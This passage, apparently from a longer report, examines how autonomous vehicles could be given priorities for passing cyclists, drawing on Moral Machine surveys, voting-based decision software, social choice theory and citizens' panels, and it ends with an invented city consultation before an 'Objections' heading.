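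Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though women had the stronger preference.

Preferences differed more between countries. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters based on their preferences. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people.

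Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because they were more used to seeing people break rules with little punishment. In ordinary driving, people in such places might also care less about whether a car crosses a solid centre line. If so, a developer who used one worldwide average would give the law more weight than local people want in some countries and less in others.

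### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the website's data to build software that makes the choice itself. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Because people can't vote in the split second before a crash, the software uses models of them to vote in their place.

The software describes each outcome by a list of 23 numbers, *x*, such as how many girls would die and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each person has a list of weights, *β*, with one weight for each number. The weighted sum, *β·x*, is the outcome's average *utility*, a measure of how acceptable the person finds it. People aren't fully consistent, so the model adds random variation. The probability that someone prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

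Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.5 when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as *x* becomes much better than *z*. The software chooses the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

Next, it averages the weights of all 1.3 million people. In an emergency, it uses the averages to calculate a utility for each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this as a last resort, when there is no technical solution and the law doesn't settle what the vehicle should do.

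They prove that, under their model, this averaging agrees with voting. Suppose the average weights give *x* a higher utility than *z*. Then any ranking with *x* above *z* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Under most common voting rules, the outcome with the highest utility is therefore a winner. These rules include *plurality*, which counts first-place rankings, and the *Borda count*, which gives an outcome one point for every outcome ranked below it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the approach to a different definition of "better", under which one outcome beats another if a majority prefers it, and finds that the same outcome wins.

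The result of Noothigattu and colleagues applies to the averaged model, and averaging can already have overruled a majority, so the choice of voting rule may matter more than these proofs suggest. Suppose three residents compare the close pass, which has a penalty of 3 on the cyclist's comfort, with the wide pass, which has a penalty of 2 on the law. Two of them give comfort and law a weight of 1 each, so they mildly prefer the wide pass, with its weighted penalty of 2, to the close pass, with 3. The third gives comfort a weight of 1 and law a weight of 5, which makes the penalty 3 for the close pass and 10 for the wide pass. The wide pass wins a vote by 2 to 1. But the average weight on law is about 2.3, which raises the wide pass's penalty to about 4.7, so the averaged model chooses the close pass.

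Whether one strong preference should outweigh two mild ones is a moral question. The model also estimates the strength of a preference in an odd way, from how consistently a person answers. Someone who always spares law-abiding pedestrians gets a larger weight on legality than someone who does so two times in three. A visitor who clicked through the dilemmas using one simple rule could therefore count for more than a visitor who thought about each of them.

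Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging changes the result. They repeatedly picked a person's model at random, drew a ranking from it, and ran a Borda count on the rankings. The winner matched the averaged model's choice in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten, so conflicts like the one in the example were rare in their data. These figures measure agreement between two calculations on the same models. The researchers couldn't test whether the models match the people, because they didn't know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together. In a simulation with 20 invented voters, the models identified the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100, whereas the real visitors made about 14 comparisons each.

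The researchers acknowledge that visitors may have been badly informed or hasty, but expect much of this noise to cancel out. That holds for random mistakes, but averaging won't correct a mistake that most visitors share, such as overlooking how a close pass feels to someone on a bicycle.

A related project seems a better example for a city to follow. A few dozen people connected with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, compared ways of allocating donated food. They included donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, so they knew the service well. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Cyclists, bus drivers and highway officials could do the same for overtaking. But this method would still add up weighted violations, so it could only approximate the view of an official who thinks no amount of saved time justifies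 crossing the line.

### How much the answers can show

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and a large number of answers doesn't correct for that. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not be representative and say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as final. They point out that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers. This gives some reason to trust the differences found between countries, but it is less helpful to a city that wants to know what its own residents think, because people who rarely go online may be the ones who walk the most.

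The format may also have produced some of the preferences. Visitors had to kill one group or the other, so nobody could answer that the car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK simpler versions of the questions. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but in a different group that could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

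In a reply published with the comment, the Moral Machine's team argued that the wording had made equality attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option didn't. That option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the equality option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The team noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

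The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to state how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common answer for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, but the answers for age still leaned clearly towards sparing the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it. However, the pattern was similar among those who moved the relevant slider.

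The two sides therefore agree about gender, fitness and status. Most people who were given the option said a car should ignore them. The two sides disagree about age. In the first study, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat young and old people equally. A government that wanted to follow public opinion on age would have to decide which way of asking the question was fairer.

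Leaving out an option can distort the answers to everyday questions too. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants wanted the vehicle to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when this didn't lead to the best outcome. A survey that offered residents only the close pass and the wide pass wouldn't show whether most of them would be happy to wait.

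The scenarios were also unrealistically certain, because the car always knew who was in front of it and who would die. de Melo and colleagues found that the risk of injury to each side affects people's choices, so preferences about deaths that are certain may not apply when a car chooses between two passes that differ slightly in risk. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) look back on the Moral Machine as an experiment about a technology that didn't fully exist yet. They accept that people may predict their future reactions badly, and that researchers can't compare the answers with behaviour in a world that doesn't exist yet. That problem is shrinking, since they note that Waymo had driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024, and researchers there can now ask cyclists about vehicles that have passed them.

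Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces visitors to choose between black and white people. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want racist cars or that such cars would be acceptable. The Moral Machine's team agree that public opinion needn't decide policy, but they argue for measuring it because people won't buy or tolerate vehicles whose rules they find offensive. Germany's guidelines prohibit distinctions by age, for example, so a government that adopts them should be ready to explain itself if a vehicle kills a child to spare an adult. *How does the method change what we measure?* likewise says that dilemma studies aren't meant as a blueprint for how cars should behave, though they can inform debate and show where intuition conflicts with moral theory.

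Noothigattu and colleagues need a stronger defence because their software acts on the answers. They argue that ethicists haven't agreed on the right principles, so society's view is the best available approximation. They also want to add ethical and legal principles over time, so that the vote decides only what the principles leave open. This order seems right, but somebody has to choose the principles first. They concede that their list of features, which includes gender and profession, is contentious. Leaving a feature out would prevent it from directly influencing the vehicle, whatever the public thinks.

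### What experts add

One response to these worries is to ask people who know more about driving. *Goodness behind a wheel* mentions proposals for a "hybrid" method that combines lay intuitions with expert judgment. Two interview studies from 2025 give some idea of what experts would contribute.

Suryana and colleagues showed the cyclist video to 18 experts, 12 from academia and six from industry. They recruited them through their professional networks and referrals, after inviting 35 people. The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories. Safety consistently came first, compliance with the law was more flexible, and efficiency, comfort and public acceptance were open to trade-offs. From this, the researchers propose that a vehicle may depart from a rule, within limits, when strict compliance would undermine important values.

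That proposal amounts to a partial ordering of priorities, and it would permit some wide passes. But the interviews can support it only if these experts are the right people to ask, and none of them took part as a representative of cyclists, passengers or a traffic authority. The researchers also asked the experts to rank a list of reasons, which would be the closest thing to a vote on priorities, but left those answers for a later paper.

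Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 experts about two crash scenarios. Of these experts, 33 had direct experience of developing autonomous vehicles, ten worked in related areas such as traffic control, and three worked for regulators. About half were based in Switzerland, and most of the others worked in Western countries. In the first scenario, a vehicle comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the vehicle, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement.

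After each answer, the interviewer changed the facts to see whether the expert would stick to that answer. The interviewer might add people, make somebody a child or put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

| Response when the facts changed | Experts |
|---|---|
| Kept both answers | 13 |
| Changed both answers | 8 |
| Changed only the answer about the bend | 6 |
| Changed only the answer about the boulder | 2 |
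| Wavered without settling on a new answer | 11 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, and ten thought obeying the rules of the road was most important. Experts could give the same answer for very different reasons. Some wanted the car to steer towards a single person rather than a group because that would save more lives, while others chose this because one person's movements are easier to predict than a group's. Another expert thought saving a bus full of children would be better for the company's public relations, but then wasn't sure, because the car would still kill somebody.

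The interviewers asked different people different follow-up questions, so these counts don't show how common each view is among experts. But 27 of the 46 changed an answer or wavered after a few questions, even though they work in the field. A survey would have recorded their first answers as their opinions. Survey answers from people who have never thought about the subject are probably even less settled.

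### Training a vehicle on people's reactions

Developers can also train the software directly on people's reactions, without a survey. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of behaviours, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the software learns to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. *The Ethical Decision Head*, a paper from August 2026, applies this method to collisions that braking can't prevent, where the software can keep the vehicle on course, swerve left or swerve right.

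The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Human raters chose the more ethical manoeuvre from each pair they were shown. If the reward model gives the two manoeuvres scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))). This formula closely resembles the one in the voting system, where a larger gap in utility also makes the preference more certain. The learned scores made up 70% of the reward, and fixed safety constraints the other 30%.

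The researchers then compared the software's choices with a utilitarian standard, which favours the manoeuvre that harms the fewest pedestrians. The software met this standard in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained it on a reward they had designed, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the software had faithfully learned this preference.

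There are good reasons to doubt this. The feedback came from only two raters, as the paper acknowledges. The trained software also never swerved left, although that was the right choice in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for inaction might explain why it stayed on course so often, but not why it would swerve right and never left. Elsewhere, the paper says the reward model overfitted to noise in the feedback, which explains the pattern better. The 90.3% also can't be a single score on 40 scenarios, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

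Measuring "accuracy" also requires someone to decide whether to judge the software against the theory or the feedback. The researchers counted any departure from the utilitarian standard as an error. If a city wanted its vehicles to reflect residents' preferences, and residents really did prefer self-sacrifice, the same departures would count as successes.

### When the voters have no common ranking

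Even if the council finds the right people, asks good questions and gets sincere, considered answers, those answers may not combine into a ranking.

In a hypothetical example, a council puts the priorities of comfort, law and time to a vote in pairs. The cyclists, the traffic authority and the operator each have one vote. The cyclists rank comfort first, then law, then time. The traffic authority ranks law first, then time, then comfort. The operator ranks time first, then comfort, then law.

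| Choice | Cyclists | Traffic authority | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort or law | Comfort | Law | Comfort | Comfort wins 2 to 1 |
| Law or time | Law | Law | Time | Law wins 2 to 1 |
| Time or comfort | Comfort | Time | Time | Time wins 2 to 1 |

Majorities prefer comfort to law, law to time, and time to comfort, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. If the council instead holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining priority, whichever priority enters last will win, so the official who writes the agenda can choose the result.

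Cycles needn't be common. If three voters each ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur 1 time in 18. But stakeholders don't rank options at random, and a council is most likely to need a vote when their interests conflict.

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that none can fully solve the problem when there are three or more options. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. He showed that no such rule can meet these conditions together:

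- If everyone ranks comfort above time, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of comfort against law depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting on pairs of priorities meets all of these conditions, but the result can be a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks the second condition. In the example, all three priorities tie with 3 points each. Suppose the authority then swaps law and time, so that it ranks time first, law second and comfort last. Time gets 4 points, comfort 3 and law 2. Comfort is now ahead of law, although nobody has changed how they rank those two. The council could avoid both problems by always adopting the authority's ranking, but then the other rankings wouldn't count.

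The second condition matters for vehicles because the available options change from road to road. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options in which the Borda winner loses when two of the losing options are removed. Their own system avoids this because removing a losing outcome doesn't change which of the others has the highest average utility. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the system because it uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But it has to assume that a weight of 5 means the same thing for everybody, and it may give people a reason to exaggerate. *Classes of Aggregation Rules* leaves protection against such manipulation to future research.

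A council can sometimes avoid voting cycles by asking a narrower question, such as what the minimum passing distance should be. Suppose each voter has a favourite distance and likes others less the farther they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the middle favourite then beats every other distance in a paired vote. If the cyclists want 2 metres, the authority 1.5 and the operator 1, then 1.5 metres beats each alternative by 2 votes to 1.

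The council could also ask voters to rank actions instead of priorities. If each voter applied their priority ordering lexicographically to the earlier scores for the three manoeuvres, they would rank the manoeuvres as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | Wide pass | Following | Close pass |
| Traffic authority | Close pass | Following | Wide pass |
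| Operator | Wide pass | Close pass | Following |

The wide pass gets two of the three first choices and beats each alternative by 2 to 1, so the authority loses the vote and the vehicle crosses the line. The cyclists want the wide pass for comfort, and the operator wants it mainly to save time. They agree on what to do but not on why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. He argues that such agreements let people with different principles settle practical matters.

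A vote on actions won't always work either. On a narrower road, even a close pass might put a wheel over the line and score 1 on law, while the wide pass might take slightly longer and score 1 on time. The cyclists' ranking stays the same, but the authority prefers following, then the close pass, then the wide pass, and the operator prefers the close pass, then the wide pass, then following. The wide pass beats following, following beats the close pass, and the close pass beats the wide pass. The council would need a way to break the cycle, or a different vote for each kind of road.

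### The ethical choices behind any count

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that designers can't avoid ethical choices by having a machine follow society's views, because society has no single aggregate view. Designers have to construct one by deciding whose views count (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*). They can't leave these decisions to the machine, because it can't derive an aggregate view without them.

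The vote among the cyclists, the authority and the operator shows how much the result can depend on who has standing to vote. If the council gives passengers a fourth vote and they share the operator's ranking, time beats comfort by 3 to 1 and ties with law, so no priority beats it. If the fourth vote goes to pedestrians who share the cyclists' ranking, comfort beats law by 3 to 1 and ties with time, so comfort is unbeaten instead. The council's choice of fourth voter changes which priority is unbeaten, even though the three original voters keep the same rankings.

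How preferences are measured matters as much. In Bigman and Gray's data, the public wants cars to ignore gender when the question allows that answer, and to save women when it doesn't. The method of combining answers also changes the result. With the same three residents, a vote produces a wide pass, while an average of their weights produces a close one.

Every other method arguably has the same difficulty. An expert committee also needs members, questions and a way to settle disagreements. Baum accepts much of this, noting that approaches that don't rely on society's views face similar choices, such as whether to count future generations. He thinks these choices can matter more than whether to use social choice at all. His argument is therefore no reason to stop asking people, but a council has to give its own reasons for whom it asked, what it asked them and how it counted the answers,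 because the survey's results can't be used to justify those choices.

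## Deliberation before a vehicle is deployed

*Deliberation* is structured discussion in which participants hear evidence, exchange reasons and may change their views. A survey about cyclists and autonomous vehicles mostly collects first reactions, and respondents do not have to defend their answers. A council that uses deliberation hears from fewer people than a survey would reach, but those people know more about the question by the time they answer.

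A resident who drives everywhere and sees cyclists only from her car might choose the close pass in a survey because it is quick and legal. In a deliberation, she would learn that waiting behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h adds 12 seconds to the trip for every 100 metres, if the vehicle could otherwise travel at 30 km/h. She would also meet cyclists and hear what a close pass is like on a wet road, and they would hear about the appointment she is afraid of missing. She might still prefer the close pass afterwards, but she would have had to explain why to someone who would be passed that way.

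Discussion also lets people question the options, which a questionnaire listing three manoeuvres does not. Somebody may ask why that road has a solid line, or whether the vehicle could stay far enough back to stop bothering the cyclist.

A *deployment-time consultation* sets a vehicle's priorities for a particular place and service before the service starts there. People who aren't consulted may resent the vehicles, whatever priorities the vehicles have. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes San Francisco residents who objected that nobody had asked them. One wrote that the vehicles were "being foisted on the people of SF without their consent", and hoped that the state regulator would allow more local participation. We can't tell from a few angry comments how common the feeling was, but these residents objected to the procedure, so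 making the vehicles safer or more polite wouldn't resolve their complaint.

### How a mini-public works

A city can't hold this conversation with everyone, so it may use a *mini-public*, a group of citizens chosen by lottery to deliberate on a public question. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose mini-publics for decisions about personal data, because asking each person whose data a system collects, such as people who walk past a camera, is often impossible. Cyclists are in much the same position, since a vehicle can't ask each one how much room to leave.

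The process usually has four steps:

1. The organisers write to several thousand random addresses. From the people who volunteer, they draw a panel that resembles the population in age, sex, education and anything else that matters for the topic.
2. The members learn about the subject. They read a briefing and question witnesses, who should include people who disagree with one another.
3. They discuss it in small groups with a facilitator, who keeps to the question and makes sure everyone gets to speak.
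4. They draft recommendations, vote on them and send them to the authority with their reasons.

A citizens' jury typically has between a dozen and about 50 members and meets for a few days. Citizens' assemblies are larger and take longer. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members and a chair, and spent five weekends on the question in 2016 and 2017. France's climate convention had 150 members, who met for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020.

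These panels are too small to measure public opinion. If a perfectly random panel of 40 split 24 to 16, support in the whole city could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. By the time they vote, the members have also heard things that other residents haven't, so their vote is better evidence of what residents might think if they had time to look into the matter.

There is good evidence that people change their minds in these settings. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, and also surveyed a control group that didn't take part. The participants' policy views moved a long way towards those of the other party's supporters. Other research on such events suggests that after deliberating, more participants rank the options as though they lay along a single line, especially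 on unfamiliar topics. This makes voting cycles less likely and the rankings easier to combine.

Participants might also change their minds because somebody manipulated them. Simon Niemeyer examined this possibility in a citizens' jury on a disputed road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Before the hearings, campaigners' slogans strongly influenced the 12 jurors' positions. Afterwards, the jurors' positions better matched their own beliefs and values. In experiments that James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson reported in 2003, slanted newspaper articles shifted people's opinions. The shift persisted when people talked to others who had read articles with the same slant, but disappeared when they talked to people who had read articles with the opposite slant.

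Twelve jurors is a small sample, and neither study tested what happens when an organiser controls everything the participants hear. Still, the experiments suggest that a city should seat cyclists and drivers at the same tables.

### Public dialogues on self-driving vehicles

Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizen consultations, held the largest series of dialogues. It began in January 2018 with a debate in Conflans, La Rochelle, Rennes, Toulouse and Sophia Antipolis. More than 350 people took part, according to Forum Vies Mobiles, a mobility think tank that helped launch it. Participants received a news magazine a few days earlier to prepare them (Missions Publiques, 2019). Missions Publiques' *International Citizens' Dialogue on Driverless Mobility* describes a second round in 2019, in seventeen places in nine countries, on future scenarios, trust and policy. Participants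 spent a full day on six working sessions and watched four information videos.

In *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility*, Chng, Kong and colleagues analysed dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia. They found optimism in every city, but participants had less trust in more automated vehicles. Participants preferred driverless public transport to other ways of introducing the technology, and they trusted national governments most to lead its development.

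Chng and colleagues suspect that their result on trust partly reflects the usual way of explaining automation as a series of levels, which makes each level sound harder, and therefore more dangerous, than the one below. If so, a different explanation of the same technology might have produced a different result.

It is less clear what cities did with the conclusions. POLIS's *Lille's citizens share their views on driverless mobility* reports that Lille's metropolitan authority wished to use them in its new mobility plan, which is not a commitment to do so. The conclusions were also very general. A preference for public transport can help a city decide which services to license, but it doesn't help an engineer decide how a driverless bus should pass a cyclist.

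The British government has held several dialogues. The consultancy Traverse ran workshops on connected and automated vehicles for it, and CIHT's *Public reluctant over shared driverless cars* (2019) summarises the results. Participants were generally positive about the technology but expected it to take two or three decades to become common, and many didn't want to give up owning a car. In the foreword to the Department for Transport's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, the official in charge guaranteed participants that their views would influence the technology's design and development. TransportXtra (2020) reports that an independent evaluation found the dialogue had some effect on policy but could have been linked more closely to policy-making. The department paid for another series of large public events in 2022. Researchers at the University of Leeds held eight workshops in 2024,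 and UKERC's *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles A Multi-Method Study* reports that people's priorities differed from those of policy-makers and developers.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes the most useful of these exercises for the cyclist problem, a set of six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. The workshops were about the British legal requirement that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government has to publish principles that spell this out. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, sorted scenario cards and discussed what evidence would convince them. The department wanted the results in time for a public consultation on its draft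 principles, planned for spring 2026.

The organisers asked before and after the workshops whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging these vehicles.

| Answer | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, mostly because people who had been unsure made up their minds. But there was no control group, and the organisers went beyond neutral facts by showing participants a graph on which a careful and competent driver was much better than an average one. The report says that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this difference, and that the explanation may have created support that the law's wording alone would not have had. Participants were therefore supporting the standard shown in the graph at least as much as the wording itself.

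Some information changed few participants' minds. When they saw how many people British drivers kill or seriously injure, those who already thought most drivers were careful found the number proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who thought otherwise found it high. The few who did change their minds included a non-driver who realised how often she heard about accidents on the main road near her home.

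Almost the same dispute about cyclists arose in the workshops. Some drivers in Acle wanted vehicles to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. Some non-drivers there wanted them to follow the Highway Code strictly, or to break the law only to avoid an accident. In Stirling, non-drivers raised the problem of vehicles driving too close to cyclists. Because drivers and non-drivers met separately, neither group had to respond to the other. Separate meetings may have helped non-drivers to speak freely, since several of them felt unsafe on the road, but a joint session at the end could have tested whether the groups kept their positions after hearing each other.

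The researchers thought most of the behaviours participants listed might carry over easily to an automated vehicle, but some, such as showing common sense or intuition, might be harder to define. They recommended describing how a vehicle should behave in common manoeuvres and difficult situations. A city that wanted usable answers about cyclists would have to do the same.

### What people mean by a priority

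A panel on a different technology shows how asking people directly for their priorities can go wrong. In *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing*, Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues (2026) asked 48 residents of London and Hampshire to guide research on a method that turns fibre-optic cables into vibration sensors. The panel met three times in May and June 2025, for 11 hours in all, and discussed five themes: the environment, city infrastructure, health and community, surveillance and crime, and governance and costs.

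People worried a great deal about surveillance, and some feared that the cables could track their movements or pick up conversations. Yet when the London members voted on which themes were priorities at the start of the last workshop, surveillance and crime got 4 votes for and 18 against. Dalgleish and colleagues think that some members took "priority" to mean a use they wanted to encourage. If so, those members would have seen a vote for surveillance as a vote for more of it, although the researchers would also have counted work on preventing abuse.

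The word "priority" is just as ambiguous when people discuss driving. A resident who says that cyclists' comfort should be a priority may mean that it should rank above the law, that the city should build more cycle lanes, or simply that it matters. Only the first meaning is an instruction about overtaking, and a vehicle that followed it would cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, even where that is illegal.

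Members also cast the same vote for different reasons. Some chose what mattered most to them personally, others what they thought would do the most good, and others what they thought the technology could do. One would have picked health but couldn't see how the cables would help. If a resident ranked cyclists' comfort low because she doubted that a vehicle could detect it, an engineer who saw only the ranking would conclude that she didn't care, when the right response would be to build a better sensor.

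The voting method also mattered. In London, the environment did best of all themes in the early vote, with 14 for and 2 against. At the end of the day, when each member had a single vote for a specific question, no environmental question got any. Some members may have changed their minds during the discussions, but a theme that everyone ranks second also gets no votes when each person has only one. Dalgleish and colleagues advise reading the votes together with the discussions, which is sensible for research, but deciding how a vehicle should behave requires a more definite result.

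### Starting from scenes instead of values

The design process that Rakow and colleagues propose avoids asking for priorities in the abstract. Developers use a model of traffic to find situations in which values may conflict, then ask stakeholders about those situations. It has five steps:

1. Developers write down deliberately cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. They build a simple model of how the vehicle and other road users typically interact, giving each its own goals, beliefs and possible actions.
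3. They search the model for conflicts, either by simulation or by *reachability analysis*, which works systematically through the states that the model can get into.
4. They show the conflicts to stakeholders, as descriptions, animations or interactive simulations, and discuss them.
5. They correct the assumptions and the model, then repeat the search and the discussion until the results fit what stakeholders expect.

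Their example is cyclists who feel intimidated when vehicles pass too closely. The developers first model a vehicle that gives little weight to other people's comfort. The search then finds passes that are legal, and safe by the vehicle's own estimate, but still cause discomfort. The developers show stakeholders these passes in different lighting and on different road surfaces. The answers may reveal that splashing, noise or a blocked view matters as well as distance.

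The developers' assumptions should be cautious, because a lax one can hide a problem from the participants, while an overly cautious one wastes only a little of their time. In an invented example, the model covers gaps of 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, three speeds, wet and dry roads, and day and night, which makes 48 possible passes. If the developers assume that cyclists mind any gap under 2 metres, the search flags 36 of them. Cyclists look at these and say that 1.5 metres is fine on dry roads but that they get soaked on wet ones. The developers remove the six dry passes at 1.5 metres, which leaves 30. If they had assumed at the start that cyclists mind only gaps under 1.5 metres, the search would have flagged 24 passes, and somebody would have had to raise the six wet ones unprompted.

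The search can only find conflicts among things that somebody put in the model. If the model doesn't include water, for example, the search will never find a conflict that involves splashing. The conversation with cyclists can therefore reveal conflicts that the software missed, as well as confirm those it found.

Rakow and colleagues report no trial of this proposal with stakeholders. The British workshops with scenario cards and the interviews in which experts watched a video of the cyclist scene come close to the fourth step, but in neither case did the researchers correct a model of the vehicle and return to the same people with new scenes. The proposal also doesn't specify who the stakeholders are or what to do when they disagree. Its stopping point assumes that one vehicle could satisfy all their expectations, which may not be true for a cyclist and a passenger who is running late.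 A mini-public has procedures for choosing participants and handling disagreement, so it makes sense to combine it with this proposal.

### A consultation for one city

In this example, a company wants to run robotaxis (driverless taxis) in a medium-sized city. The council agrees to consider the proposal, but wants to settle how the vehicles will treat cyclists before they carry any passengers. Details are invented unless a source is named.

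The council draws 40 residents by lottery. Its basic quotas are 20 men and 20 women, ten people aged 18 to 34, ten over 65, and eight with a health condition. These are the same proportions as in *What Type of Self-Driving Vehicle Do Citizens Imagine?*, a dialogue in five European countries. The council adds two quotas of its own. A third of households have no car, as in Leicester, so 13 members must come from such households. Eight must cycle every week, more than cyclists' share of the population, because cyclists have the most to lose here. The council will publish the cyclists' votes separately so that everyone can see whether the extra places changed a result.

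People who shouldn't have a vote can still give evidence. The panel hears from a company engineer, a traffic police officer, a taxi driver, a cycling group and commuters from the next town. Panel members can also call a witness of their own.

They meet on four Saturdays for six hours each. On the first, they ride in the vehicle and learn how it detects cyclists. They also take turns sitting on a stationary bicycle on a closed road while a professional driver passes at measured distances, first on dry tarmac and then on wet. On the second and third, they work through scenes the developers found with their model. In each, the cyclist is riding at 15 km/h, the vehicle could legally drive at 30 km/h, and the oncoming lane is empty.

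| Scene | What the members see | What the answers help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A | Solid line, dry road, next legal place to pass 250 metres ahead (a 30-second delay) | The starting point |
| B | As A, but 1.5 km ahead (a three-minute delay) | Whether a long enough delay changes the answer |
| C | As A, on a wet road | Whether the gap should depend on the surface |
| D | As B, with five cars queuing behind | Whether other people's delay counts |
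| E | As B, but with a broken line that vehicles may cross | Whether the law or the manoeuvre itself was the obstacle |

Before discussing each scene, the members privately write down what the vehicle should do, why, and what would change their answer. The facilitators avoid the word "priority". They also ask separately whether the members think the vehicle can do what they want, so that doubts about sensors don't lower the scores members give to comfort.

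Scene E reveals differences between members who voted alike in scene B. Suppose two members both refuse to let the vehicle cross the solid line in scene B, one because crossing is illegal and the other because they find it alarming when a vehicle swings out around a cyclist, whatever the markings. In scene E, where the line is broken, the first member lets the vehicle pass and the second doesn't. If the council had asked only about scene B, it would have missed this disagreement.

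On the last Saturday, the members vote on rules.

| Matter | Rule | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 1.5 metres in the dry and 2 metres in the wet; no delay justifies less | 36 to 4 |
| Following | Stay at least three seconds behind the cyclist, which is 12.5 metres at 15 km/h | 33 to 7 |
| Solid line | Don't cross it to save time, however long the delay | 29 to 11 |
| Long delays | If the delay would exceed two minutes, take another legal route if that is quicker | 34 to 6 |
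| Ties | Ignore differences of less than ten seconds | 31 to 9 |
| Queues | Pull in where it is safe once five vehicles are waiting | 21 to 19 |

An engineer can implement these rules because they set a minimum gap, put the law above travel time in every case, and specify how large a difference in time must be to count. A ranking of comfort, law and time would have left all of that to the developer. The rules also determine what the vehicle does in each scene. In scene A, the lane is too narrow for the vehicle to pass with a gap of 1.5 metres without crossing the line, so it follows for 30 seconds. In scene B, it looks for another route. In scene E, it moves out and passes with the full gap.

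The first draft will still have gaps, so the engineers show the panel what the vehicle would do in a dozen scenes that the members haven't discussed. In one, the sensors can't detect whether the road is wet, and the vehicle drives as if it were dry. Most members find that unacceptable and add a rule that an uncertain surface counts as wet. Otherwise, a programmer would have picked the default, probably without realising that it mattered to anyone.

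The vote on queues is too close for a panel of 40 to settle, so the panel passes the question to the council with the reasons on each side. The councillors, whom voters can remove, decide it. On their own initiative, the members also ask the highway authority to review the solid line on two of the roads in the scenes, because they see no safety reason for it. A broken line would remove the conflict there for human drivers as well.

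### Objections

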